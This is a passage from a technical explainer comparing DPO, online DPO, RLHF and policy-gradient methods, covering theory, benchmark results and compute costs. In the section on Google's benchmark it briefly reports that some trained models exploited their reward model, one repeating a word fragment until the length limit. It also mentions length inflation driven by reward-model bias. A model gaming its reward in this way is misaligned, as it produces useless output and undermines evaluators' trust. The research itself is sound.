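Both $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ sum to 1, so the factor in front must equal 1. The best policy for the fitted reward is therefore the one DPO already found.

The theorem holds for any set of preference pairs, however small or noisy. It compares DPO with RLHF on a learned reward, so the policy they share can still score poorly on the true reward.

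The data-processing inequality makes the gap in the trials look even stranger. Processing a dataset cannot add information about its source, so a reward model holds no more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and scoring fresh samples with it doesn't add any.

### Responses that the data do not cover

DPO and RLHF can reach different solutions when several fit the preference pairs equally well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (October 2026), gives an example with three responses, where the only preference pair ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ and the reference model never produces $y_3$.

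| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DPO, for any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1 | $\alpha$ | 0 | $1-\alpha$ |
| RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy in the DPO row minimises the loss, including one that produces $y_3$ 99% of the time. The loss compares only $y_1$ with $y_2$, and the gap between them is already infinite. RLHF avoids $y_3$ because giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. (The survey's caption allows $\alpha = 0$ and excludes 1, which looks like a slip.)

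This example relies on a preference so certain that the reward gap becomes infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can fail in the same way with bounded rewards and a nearly perfect fit. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both 0.01 too low. The gap between them is exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But each response has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its optimal probability, and the rest goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence is then infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be large rather than infinite.

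Song and colleagues express this as a difference in *coverage*. Their guarantee for DPO depends on $C$, the largest factor by which any policy could make a response more likely than the reference model does. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best objective value by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt\varepsilon$. This bound is far too loose to be useful for language models. Even the short GPT-2 continuations had more than $10^{112}$ possibilities, so at least one had a reference probability below $10^{-112}$, which puts $C$ above $10^{112}$.

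RLHF needs coverage only for policies near the reference model. Its optimised policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which has a divergence of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]$$

If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the two expected rewards differ by at most $2R$, so the divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20.

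This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a policy with a divergence of 20 can still give probability 0.5 to a response whose reference probability is about $10^{-18}$. The argument also requires bounded rewards. RLHF programs usually bound them by clipping or normalising the reward model's scores, but DPO's implicit reward is unbounded.

Weak KL control seems to explain only part of the gap between DPO and PPO. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO in a method called HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on stored pairs and measures the penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69 to 49, but HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO.

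Missing responses do not always cause trouble, because a network can generalise to them. In a simplified version of an example from Song and colleagues, three responses, D, E and F, have logits of $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$, so one parameter controls all three. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, $\theta$ starts at 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the data compare only D with E, DPO raises $\theta$ to 1 and the policy becomes $(0.090, 0.245, 0.665)$. This is the optimal policy, even though the data contain no comparisons with F. E's probability fell from 1/3 to 0.245 despite E beating D, so optimising the objective required likelihood displacement in this example.

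### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

If the rewards of D, E and F are instead 2, 0 and 1, the optimal policy is $(0.665, 0.090, 0.245)$, which no value of $\theta$ can produce. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when it cannot represent the right answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* uses this case, with different labels, to show that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

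Suppose comparisons of E with F vastly outnumber all others. F's reward is 1 higher than E's, so DPO again raises $\theta$ to about 1.

| Policy | D (reward 2) | E (reward 0) | F (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.42 |
| Optimum without the restriction | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.58 |

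DPO's loss weights each pair by how often people compared it, so when no available reward matches every pair, the most frequent pairs determine the result. If most comparisons had been between D and F, DPO would have moved $\theta$ to −0.5 and raised the expected reward to 1.20. In two-stage RLHF, a separate reward model with enough capacity can learn all three rewards, and reinforcement learning then finds the best available $\theta$.

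This failure occurs even with good coverage. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so $C$ is only 3. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO doesn't apply because it assumes an accurate implicit reward, which this policy cannot represent.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express and that would not change the RLHF solution. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, a Llama 3.1 8B model scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The gain suggests that misspecification does harm in practice. The experiment did not include PPO or REINFORCE, so it does not show how much of DPO's deficit against those methods is due to misspecification.

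Language models are far more flexible than a policy with one parameter, but they have limits too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for some simple pass-or-fail checks, no standard language model can match the target distribution, which is the original model's distribution restricted to responses that pass. To match it, a model would have to choose its first token according to how many of the possible endings will pass, which can be much harder to compute than whether a finished response passes.

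Reward models can also be too weak, and then DPO has the advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows which method does better on the true objective, given unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
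| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; equal if both can express the same functions |

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using another model as the source of true rewards. To weaken the policy, they froze half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and an online version of DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. RLHF did worse when both were weak, which they attributed to an especially poor reward model.

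They also cite the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper as a case where PPO lost to DPO because of a weak reward model. That reading is doubtful, since DPO also won when PPO trained on the true rewards.

### A gap that remains under controlled conditions

Swamy and colleagues tested their own theorem by removing as many differences between the methods as they could. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Policies and reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same human preference pairs. The reward models added only a linear layer that outputs the score.

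Both versions used the same optimiser, DPO, with identical settings. The offline version trained on the human pairs. The online version sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. It did this only once for the whole dataset, so "online" here means one round of fresh data rather than continuous sampling.

The online version won with the same number of gradient steps, as judged by GPT-4o. When the team trained on smaller fractions of the human data, the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. A round of online training also improved models already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second pass over the human pairs.

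The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of where the responses come from, because the best and worst of 25 samples may differ more clearly in quality than the two summaries in a typical human comparison. That could make the online pairs easier to learn from.

### Four explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap. One, the coverage argument, is that offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model. But the gap remained in their experiment even though both versions used DPO's regularisation. They also note that SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, performs well on several benchmarks.

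Another possible explanation was that the offline problem is harder to optimise, as Xu and colleagues had suggested when they compared DPO with PPO. There is no obvious reason why it should be, given the same loss and number of steps. A subtler version is that redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if it already had only one solution. To test this, the team also generated online pairs for the prompts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the training data but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against a continuing benefit from more samples, though the first batch could still have helped.

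Reward models might also be better than policies at learning from varied data. To test this, the team built a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote both responses and GPT-4o picked the winner. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO model.

The fourth explanation comes from *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Fahim Tajwar and colleagues, 2024), which found that online methods do better when the highest learned rewards lie outside the preference data, as with Response C in the worked example. This advantage requires reward models to generalise to unfamiliar responses better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues compared three scoring rules: an ordinary reward model, the sum of a policy's log probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs of the same kind as the training data, the ordinary reward model was the most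 accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. The order was the same when each rule picked the best of many new samples. Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses therefore cannot be the root cause, because the difference already appears on responses like those in the training data.

### Verification can be easier than generation

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one, a difference they call a *generation–verification gap*. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

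On this account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that follows it, searching only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, so it needs more data to find an equally good one. Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO would give the same result as RLHF if its search could be limited to the smaller set, but they know of no practical way to do that except by training a reward model first.

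An obvious objection is that the reward model and the policy in their experiment were almost the same network, so neither was limited to a smaller set of functions. They answer that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, which helps only if the function to be learned is simple. A reward model only has to give a finished summary one score. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's share has to reflect how good the likely endings are from that point on. That function is much more complicated, even when the reward it comes from is simple.

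The team first checked whether judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its samples nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. The team then looked for tasks where the gap between generation and verification should be small, so online training should lose its advantage.

In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries. With so few tokens to choose, producing a good answer is hardly more complicated than recognising one. Online training after offline DPO improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary reappears in the model's summary in the same order. Judging summaries perfectly would require the human summary for every post, and a model that had those summaries could copy them. Online training brought no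 improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached their limit.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Stored pairs cover two-word summaries much better than full ones because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward depends on a text that is not in the reward model's input. The model's scores were therefore probably poor, and no theory predicts that online training helps when the reward model is poor.

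Another prediction, still unsettled, is that with enough human data DPO should also learn the complicated function and the gap should disappear. The gap showed no sign of shrinking with the roughly 93,000 pairs available.

Shi and colleagues (ICML 2026) support the hypothesis with an example in which responses have two tokens and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, but DPO's can shrink no faster than in proportion to $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's bound is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constant factors. DPO can't benefit from the small number of relevant features because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which brings in all the other features.

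The reward model achieves that rate only with a method designed to find a few important features, which ordinary reward-model training is not. But Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the ordinary loss on between 1,000 and 9,000 real preference pairs, and the reward model judged responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when pairs were scarce.

### Whether fresh samples matter in themselves

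The remaining explanation is that training on the policy's own responses helps in itself. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a Google DeepMind study. They compared online and offline training with the IPO loss on four preference datasets, using a fixed preference model as the source of truth. At any given KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally produced better responses, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. They pooled the offline results from many settings but used only one group of settings online, so uneven tuning cannot explain the lead.

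Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations, including wider coverage, better responses in the data, a different kind of loss and larger policies, but none accounted for the gap. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two stored responses people preferred, yet they wrote worse responses. The change that reliably helped offline training was to use data generated by a model close to the starting policy. Tajwar and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. According to Song and colleagues' summary, they found that sampling from the policy and contrasting good responses with bad ones bring separate benefits and work best together.

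Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain the mechanism, given the data-processing inequality. In principle, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling.

The objection is correct about information, but a network with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere, and the training data affects where it is accurate. In the example with D, E and F, DPO had unlimited data on every pair, yet the proportions of the comparisons still determined whether the policy improved. Fresh samples shift those proportions toward responses that the policy actually produces. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both offline DPO and two-stage RLHF, even when all three have unlimited data, if the reward model and the policy can express the same functions but neither can express the right one. They also prove that online DPO can remain worse than RLHF when only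 the policy is too limited.

Some of Swamy and colleagues' own results fit this account. In the test with the narrow dataset, the stored pairs came from the SFT model, so they were already samples from the starting policy. Online training from that model did no better than offline DPO. If a simpler reward function were the whole explanation, online training should still have had some advantage, because it used a reward model. Fresh samples helped again only after offline DPO had moved the policy away from the SFT model.

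The reward model probably has a separate benefit as well, as Zhang's experiments with offline training suggest.

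## DPO with fresh samples meets policy gradients, 2024 to 2026

The DPO models that performed worse than PPO and REINFORCE were trained on fixed datasets, but DPO's loss doesn't require one. Online DPO samples both responses in each pair from the model being trained, which removes one of the main differences between DPO and the policy-gradient methods. Swamy and colleagues sampled this way for a single round. Other teams have done so throughout training and compared the results with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO.

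### How online DPO works

Online DPO repeats four steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score or compare them, using a reward model, another language model or a program that checks answers.
3. Mark a better response as preferred and a worse one as rejected.
4. Take one or more gradient steps on the DPO loss, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

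In the worked example with responses A, B and C, offline DPO never learned that C was the best because no stored pair contained it. Online DPO sometimes samples C. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, its first step averages $(0.07, -0.12, 0.05)$. The exact policy gradient, $(0.15, -0.28, 0.13)$, is about twice as long and points in almost exactly the same direction. Online DPO also reaches the same final policy as REINFORCE here, because only the optimal policy fits comparisons that include all three responses.

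Most real judges always pick the higher-scoring response, so no finite gap minimises the loss, as in the original film-review experiment. $\beta$ therefore doesn't determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model, and the stopping point matters more.

Like the gradient of the sampled KL penalty, the gradient of online DPO's average loss has two terms, one for the loss on each pair and one for the chance of sampling that pair. Programs compute only the first term and treat the samples as fixed data. Leaving out the second term is the right choice here because it rewards the model for producing pairs that are easy to label, which the model can do by writing more bad responses. In the example, following the second term from the optimal policy would raise the probability of B, the worst response.

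The number of gradient steps between sample refreshes, $s$, determines how fresh the samples are. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, offline if the samples never change, and semi-online in between. In principle, DPO can use old samples without a probability ratio to correct for staleness, because the optimal policy minimises the DPO loss whichever model generated the pairs, provided that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. But old pairs provide little information about the model's current mistakes.

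### An early test with an AI judge

Training on newly generated responses requires new preference labels, and people can't supply them fast enough. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated that visibly changing a model's behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples, so they used a large language model as the judge. At each step, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote two responses, and the large version chose between them.

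On Reddit summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO's kept rising and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. Human raters then compared the best model from each method.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

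Online training gave similar gains with the IPO and Sequence Likelihood Calibration losses. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human labels (RLHF) 6%, and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on AI labels 3%. The rest were ties. The online DPO model wrote longer responses, but its quality scores were also higher among responses of similar length.

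These margins overstate the benefit of fresh samples because the online method also used a much more capable judge. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation runs with smaller judges and used another model, Gemini Pro, to compare the results.

| Judge used in training | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small, the same size as the policy | 36% | 50% |
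| Small | 47% | 64% |
| Large | 82% | 87% |

Fresh samples did not make up for the smallest judge's poor labels. Online DPO with that judge lost to offline DPO, which had learned from human labels, though human raters scored the two about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

For a fairer comparison of the training methods, Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with the same reward model they had used for reinforcement learning from AI labels, and DPO still did better than reinforcement learning. However, this version won less than 30% of comparisons with online DPO that used the large judge's feedback directly. They had not updated the reward model during training, so it may have scored the policy's later responses inaccurately.

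Pairwise labels also discard information about how much better one response is than the other. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead asks an AI judge for scores and uses them to weight supervised training on the model's own responses. The scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI pairwise preferences did, and the method beat online DPO with an AI judge and online RLHF baselines.

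### From offline to online in stages

The most informative comparison of online DPO with a policy gradient comes from Meta. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of task with different values of $s$.

For mathematics, a program checked each answer, and DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, the prompts came from 1,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. A public reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

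The policy-gradient method was GRPO, simplified to REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, plus a KL term. The team took one step per batch, so the probability ratio was always 1 and the clip never applied. They also didn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval score adjusts for length.

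| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new samples every 5 steps | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new samples every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, new samples every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

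Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and by 12 to 23 points in chat. "Offline" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2024 trials. The offline run used responses from the starting model, labelled by the same reward model or answer checker as in the online run, so the source of its labels did not put it at a disadvantage. The online and offline chat runs also used the same settings. This is strong evidence that fresh samples themselves help, which Swamy and colleagues had doubted.

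The mathematics result is a little harder to interpret because the reference model changed with each refresh in semi-online and online DPO but stayed fixed in offline DPO. The looser constraint on the policy could explain part of the gain over offline DPO. In the chat runs, the reference model stayed fixed for every method, and the gain was larger.

Online DPO and GRPO scored about the same. Their difference in mathematics was well within the standard error of about 1.2 points. In chat, with GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO led on Arena Hard and DPO led on AlpacaEval. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, DPO led on both, by 83.1 to 75.2 on AlpacaEval and 60.1 to 55.0 on Arena Hard. The two methods used different values of $\beta$ and the team didn't compare them at equal KL divergence, so small differences between them mean little.

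Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to make DPO more like GRPO. One version averaged the loss over every pairing of a correct response with an incorrect one, and another added GRPO's loss to DPO's. Neither made a substantial difference. This result is consistent with the algebra that links group updates to pairwise ones, and it suggests that the exact weight on each pair matters less than where the responses come from.

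### How often to refresh, and what can go wrong

Refreshing the samples every 100 steps was enough in mathematics but too unstable to use in the chat runs. The chat dataset was so small that 100 steps was about three passes over the prompts. The chat runs also used $\beta = 0.01$, compared with 0.1 in mathematics, so the policy could move away from its old samples more easily. The right interval depends on how fast the policy changes in a given run.

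The team didn't test GRPO with old samples, because they considered its theory unclear in that setting. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can tolerate moderately stale data, but not whether it tolerates such data better than a policy gradient would.

Online DPO is less stable than offline DPO. Training sometimes diverged suddenly, and the team reduced this by raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are small. In mathematics, short responses were more often correct at the start, and in some runs with a fixed reference model, answers became shorter and shorter until accuracy fell. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the team chose checkpoints by reward adjusted for length.

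Likelihood displacement was less of a problem in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs. Adding an SFT term, which prevented displacement in Razin's safety experiments, brought no benefit. They attribute this to the preferred responses' log probabilities not falling much.

Fresh samples also don't prevent a model from losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Online DPO on the chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together raised Math500 to 57.3 and Arena Hard from 50.4 to 57.1.

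### Google's benchmark of 2025

Spangher and colleagues benchmarked many more algorithms on a much smaller model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 17 methods, in more than 3,500 runs. Each method got the same compute budget and a search over three values for each of three settings. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so they did not test offline DPO.

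The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge preferred each method's responses to the SFT model's. Best-of-N cloning works much like RAFT.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE without baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Online DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline tied on both tasks. The win rates come from only 200 prompts, however. For a win rate of 69%, the standard error is

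$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times0.31}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

so the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. The margin on the difference between two methods is about 9 points if their errors are independent. GRPO's 6-point lead on summaries could easily be chance, and so could a real difference of several points between DPO and REINFORCE. PPO's deficit of 10 or 11 points is just outside the margin on both tasks.

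The judge adds more uncertainty because it was only 70% accurate when Spangher and colleagues tested it. If it made random mistakes on 30% of all pairs, even a model that always beat the SFT model would score only 70%. Such mistakes push every win rate towards 50% and hide real differences. A bias shared by the judge and the reward model would favour whichever method exploited it best. Some runs did exploit the reward model, and in one of them the model answered a request for relationship advice by repeating the fragment "increa" until it reached the length limit.

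PPO's poor result may also reflect too limited a search over settings. The search covered three values of three settings, which may be too few for PPO, since it needed by far the most tuning in NVIDIA's trial. The better methods might also have improved with a lower learning rate, since DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline all did best at the lowest one tested.

These results agree with Meta's, which came from a different model, and both are consistent with the worked example. Once DPO samples from the current policy, any remaining difference from REINFORCE is too small for these experiments to detect.

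### Why many teams run DPO first

Open model developers often use both kinds of method in sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The smaller models used PPO in the last stage. The later 32-billion-parameter model used GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the next generation of these fully open models, keeps the same order and uses a modified GRPO.

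Preference training was less common in models built for long reasoning, though *Olmo 3* names SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model, as a recent exception. The sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO was still in use in October 2026, when *WildTrace*, a study of methods for detecting training data, reran those stages of Olmo 3.

To test whether the DPO stage was worth keeping, the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with and without DPO first.

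| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Running DPO first gave an advantage of 2.2 points, although each figure comes from a single evaluation run. The model without DPO often caught up on skills that reinforcement learning targeted directly, but the model with DPO kept its lead on skills that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as chat.

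DPO may also give reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reinforce. A policy gradient can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and after DPO the model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. DPO's stored pairs included responses from a stronger model, so they could demonstrate reasoning that the model being trained rarely produced itself.

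Reinforcement learning after DPO can undo some of DPO's gains. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose at both stages, from 12.7% to 35.2% with DPO and then to 67.8% with reinforcement learning.

The two stages have different objectives, so this practice doesn't show which method solves the RLHF objective better. Most of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning rewards correct answers or exact compliance with instructions. Only about a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning models are general chat, where a language model scores the responses. The team also removed the KL penalty, saying this allowed larger policy changes without causing over-optimisation. DPO is therefore the only one of the three stages that still follows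 from the RLHF objective.

### How teams build preference pairs

Offline DPO requires pairs of responses that differ clearly in quality. When the Olmo team updated the UltraFeedback recipe with better models, the results did not improve. They suspected that all the responses were now too good, which left little contrast between the preferred and rejected ones.

The remedy was to make the rejected responses worse. The table gives average scores after DPO for a 7-billion-parameter development model, which scored 51.9 before DPO.

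| Source of pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Updated recipe with newer models | 55.4 |
| With weak models always included | 56.3 |
| With the worst response always rejected as well | 57.4 |
| Strong model against weak model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds combined | 60.4 |

The strong-against-weak pairs follow Delta Learning (Geng and colleagues, 2025). A large model writes every preferred response and a small one writes every rejected response, so nobody has to judge them. Olmo 3 used Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

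DPO can improve a model even when the preferred responses aren't good enough to imitate. In a reasoning test, further SFT on the large model's responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the small model's, raised it to 72.9. DPO's gradient subtracts one response's contribution from the other's, so the model can learn from the difference between them even when both have faults.

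That difference includes style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed how much a fixed pair of models gives away. Suppose the large model uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability $p_c$ and the small model with probability $p_r$. A classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or both lack it, identifies the preferred response with accuracy

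$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the classifier is right 75% of the time without using any information about quality. More data doesn't help, because every new pair has the same bias. When the pairs come from many models, the model that uses more bullet points will sometimes write the rejected response, which weakens the cue.

Curci and colleagues then took the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset and regenerated the responses with fixed pairs of models. The original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models showed a similar pattern. Using responses from more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models tested.

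These results conflict with Olmo 3's, even though one of the fixed pairs was the same pair of Qwen3 models that worked for Olmo 3. The studies used different prompts and trained different models, and the Olmo team also tuned the amount of data and filtered some pairs by length. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences explains the conflict. Both sets of results support mixing sources, which gave Olmo 3 its highest score.

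A team can also use the model's own responses as the rejected ones. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) trained a system that writes long research reports by pairing 8,000 human-curated examples with the model's own attempts at the same tasks. Training ended with a loss of 0.024, equivalent to an implicit reward gap of about 3.7 on a typical pair. The model had learned to distinguish the two sources almost perfectly, though differences in style could have made this easy.

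In online DPO, both responses come from the current model, so neither the chosen nor the rejected responses have a consistent style of their own. The remaining risk is that the judge may prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers. Song's 2026 survey of preference data, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists the other drawbacks as the compute needed for generation and instability from low-quality samples.

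### What each method costs

Offline DPO takes little compute because it generates no responses during training. The run in *Deep-Reporter* trained a 32-billion-parameter model in a little over three hours on eight H100 GPUs, using up to 73 GiB of memory on each, even though the training responses averaged almost 7,000 tokens. Lambert considers this low barrier to experimentation DPO's most important effect.

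Online DPO gives up much of that saving because it needs a judge or reward model, and usually a separate copy of the policy to generate text. Its memory use is close to that of RLOO and GRPO. Each training step uses only two responses per prompt, but choosing the best and worst of a larger group requires generating the whole group. In Meta's study, increasing GRPO's group size from four to eight raised its accuracy on Math500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, while a group size of twelve gave 57.6%.

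| Method | Generation during training | Models besides the policy | Main tuning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | Reference, unless its log probabilities are saved | Choice of pairs, learning rate, when to stop |
| Semi-online DPO | In blocks, every few steps | Reference and a judge | The same, plus how often to refresh |
| Online DPO | At every step | Reference and a judge | Sudden divergence, changes in length |
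| RLOO and GRPO | At every step, often 4 to 8 responses per prompt | A judge, and the reference if there is a KL penalty | Group size, stale samples |
| PPO | At every batch | Reference, reward model and value model | The most settings, including those of the value model |

A program that checks answers can replace the judge in any of the online methods. With such a program and no KL penalty, GRPO needs no model other than the one being trained.

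The compute needed to generate fresh samples depends mostly on their length. Meta's runs limited responses to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. Responses from Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version used 8 machines for training and 20 for generation, and the training machines were still idle 75% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter version, generation used about 14 times as much compute as training.

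At these lengths, reinforcement learning takes far more compute than DPO. A full search over learning rates for the DPO stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, so no single run used more than about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. Extending the best of them to produce Olmo 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

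The length of reinforcement learning runs also limits tuning. The Olmo team could repeat DPO with many datasets and settings, but it could not test every choice for reinforcement learning, so it reused the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt mixture for the larger model. Better engineering cut one 7-billion-parameter run from 15 days to 6, with similar results.

Semi-online DPO could make training still more efficient. Because the generating model stays fixed between refreshes, many machines can write and score responses for the next several steps in parallel, without waiting for each update. Meta's results suggest that this loses little quality, but those runs used short responses and an 8-billion-parameter model. The efficiency gains would be largest for long responses and large models, but nobody has yet published a comparable test in that setting.
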